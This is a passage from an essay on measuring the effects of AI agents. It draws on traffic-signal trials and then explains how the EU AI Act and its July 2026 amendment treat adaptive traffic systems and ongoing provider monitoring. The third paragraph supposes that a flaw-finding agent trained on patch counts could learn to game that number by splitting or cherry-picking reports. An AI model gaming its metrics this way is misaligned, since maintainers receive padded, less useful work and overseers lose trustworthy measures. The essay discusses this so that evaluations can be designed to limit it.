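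Traffic is also unusually easy to test. Roughly the same drivers return every weekday, so engineers can run the old timing on Tuesday and the new timing on Wednesday. But if an agent shows maintainers a flaw in the first half of a trial, they will still know about it in the second half. Many agents have lasting effects, such as a signed contract or a deleted file. It is better to introduce such agents to randomly chosen groups at different times than to switch them on and off for everyone.

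A broader measure costs more. It also adds noise, as the short side-street queues in Florida did. An evaluation that includes everyone an agent might affect could easily be too imprecise to detect a moderate harm to any of them.

People and programs can exploit broad measures as well as narrow ones. If Anthropic judged Glasswing by the number of patches, staff could raise it by reporting easy flaws first or by splitting one flaw into several reports. An agent trained on that number might learn to do the same without anyone intending it, as the simulated cars learned to stop on the ramp. The share of reported flaws that maintainers repair can also mislead, because reporting fewer flaws would raise it.

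One way to limit this is to keep some measures out of the target. A company could reward an agent for serious flaws repaired, and interview 50 randomly chosen maintainers each quarter about how much time its reports took them. Interviews are a crude measure, but the agent never trains on them and nobody's bonus depends on them. It would also help to set the acceptable loss in advance, as Menlo Park did when it included side-street delay among the targets for its adaptive signals.

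### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission page of examples based on draft guidelines, classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. On that reading, a European version of the Beijing system would be high-risk because it sends new timings to the signals automatically. Green Light probably would not be, because engineers decide whether to use its advice.

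The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, makes the boundary less clear. It explains that a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function, and a supplier could argue that this describes adaptive signals exactly. But the amended definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, and the Commission gives gridlock, blocked ambulances and crashes at busy junctions as examples of what a faulty traffic control system could cause. It is also unclear whether the Act covers older systems such as SCOOT, since it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

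Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a written plan for this. An organisation that uses the system, such as a city, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. These duties come closest to the seventh check because they continue as long as the system is in use.

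The July law delayed the requirements for this category from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and Data Protection Report (2026) gives the later date for the obligations of both providers and users. The law's explanation of the delay doesn't mention Article 72, which covers the provider's monitoring and is in a different chapter. But that monitoring exists to check requirements that don't apply until December 2027, so it can have little effect before then.

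Even after that date, many installations may be exempt from the new requirements. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly.

The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and making a pedestrian wait an extra minute usually harms none of these. A city could therefore fully meet its monitoring duties without measuring that wait. The rules apply even less to flaw-finding agents, since the Commission's examples exclude a system used solely for cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. The template could include a section where providers list the people a system affects but doesn't measure, though the law doesn't require one.
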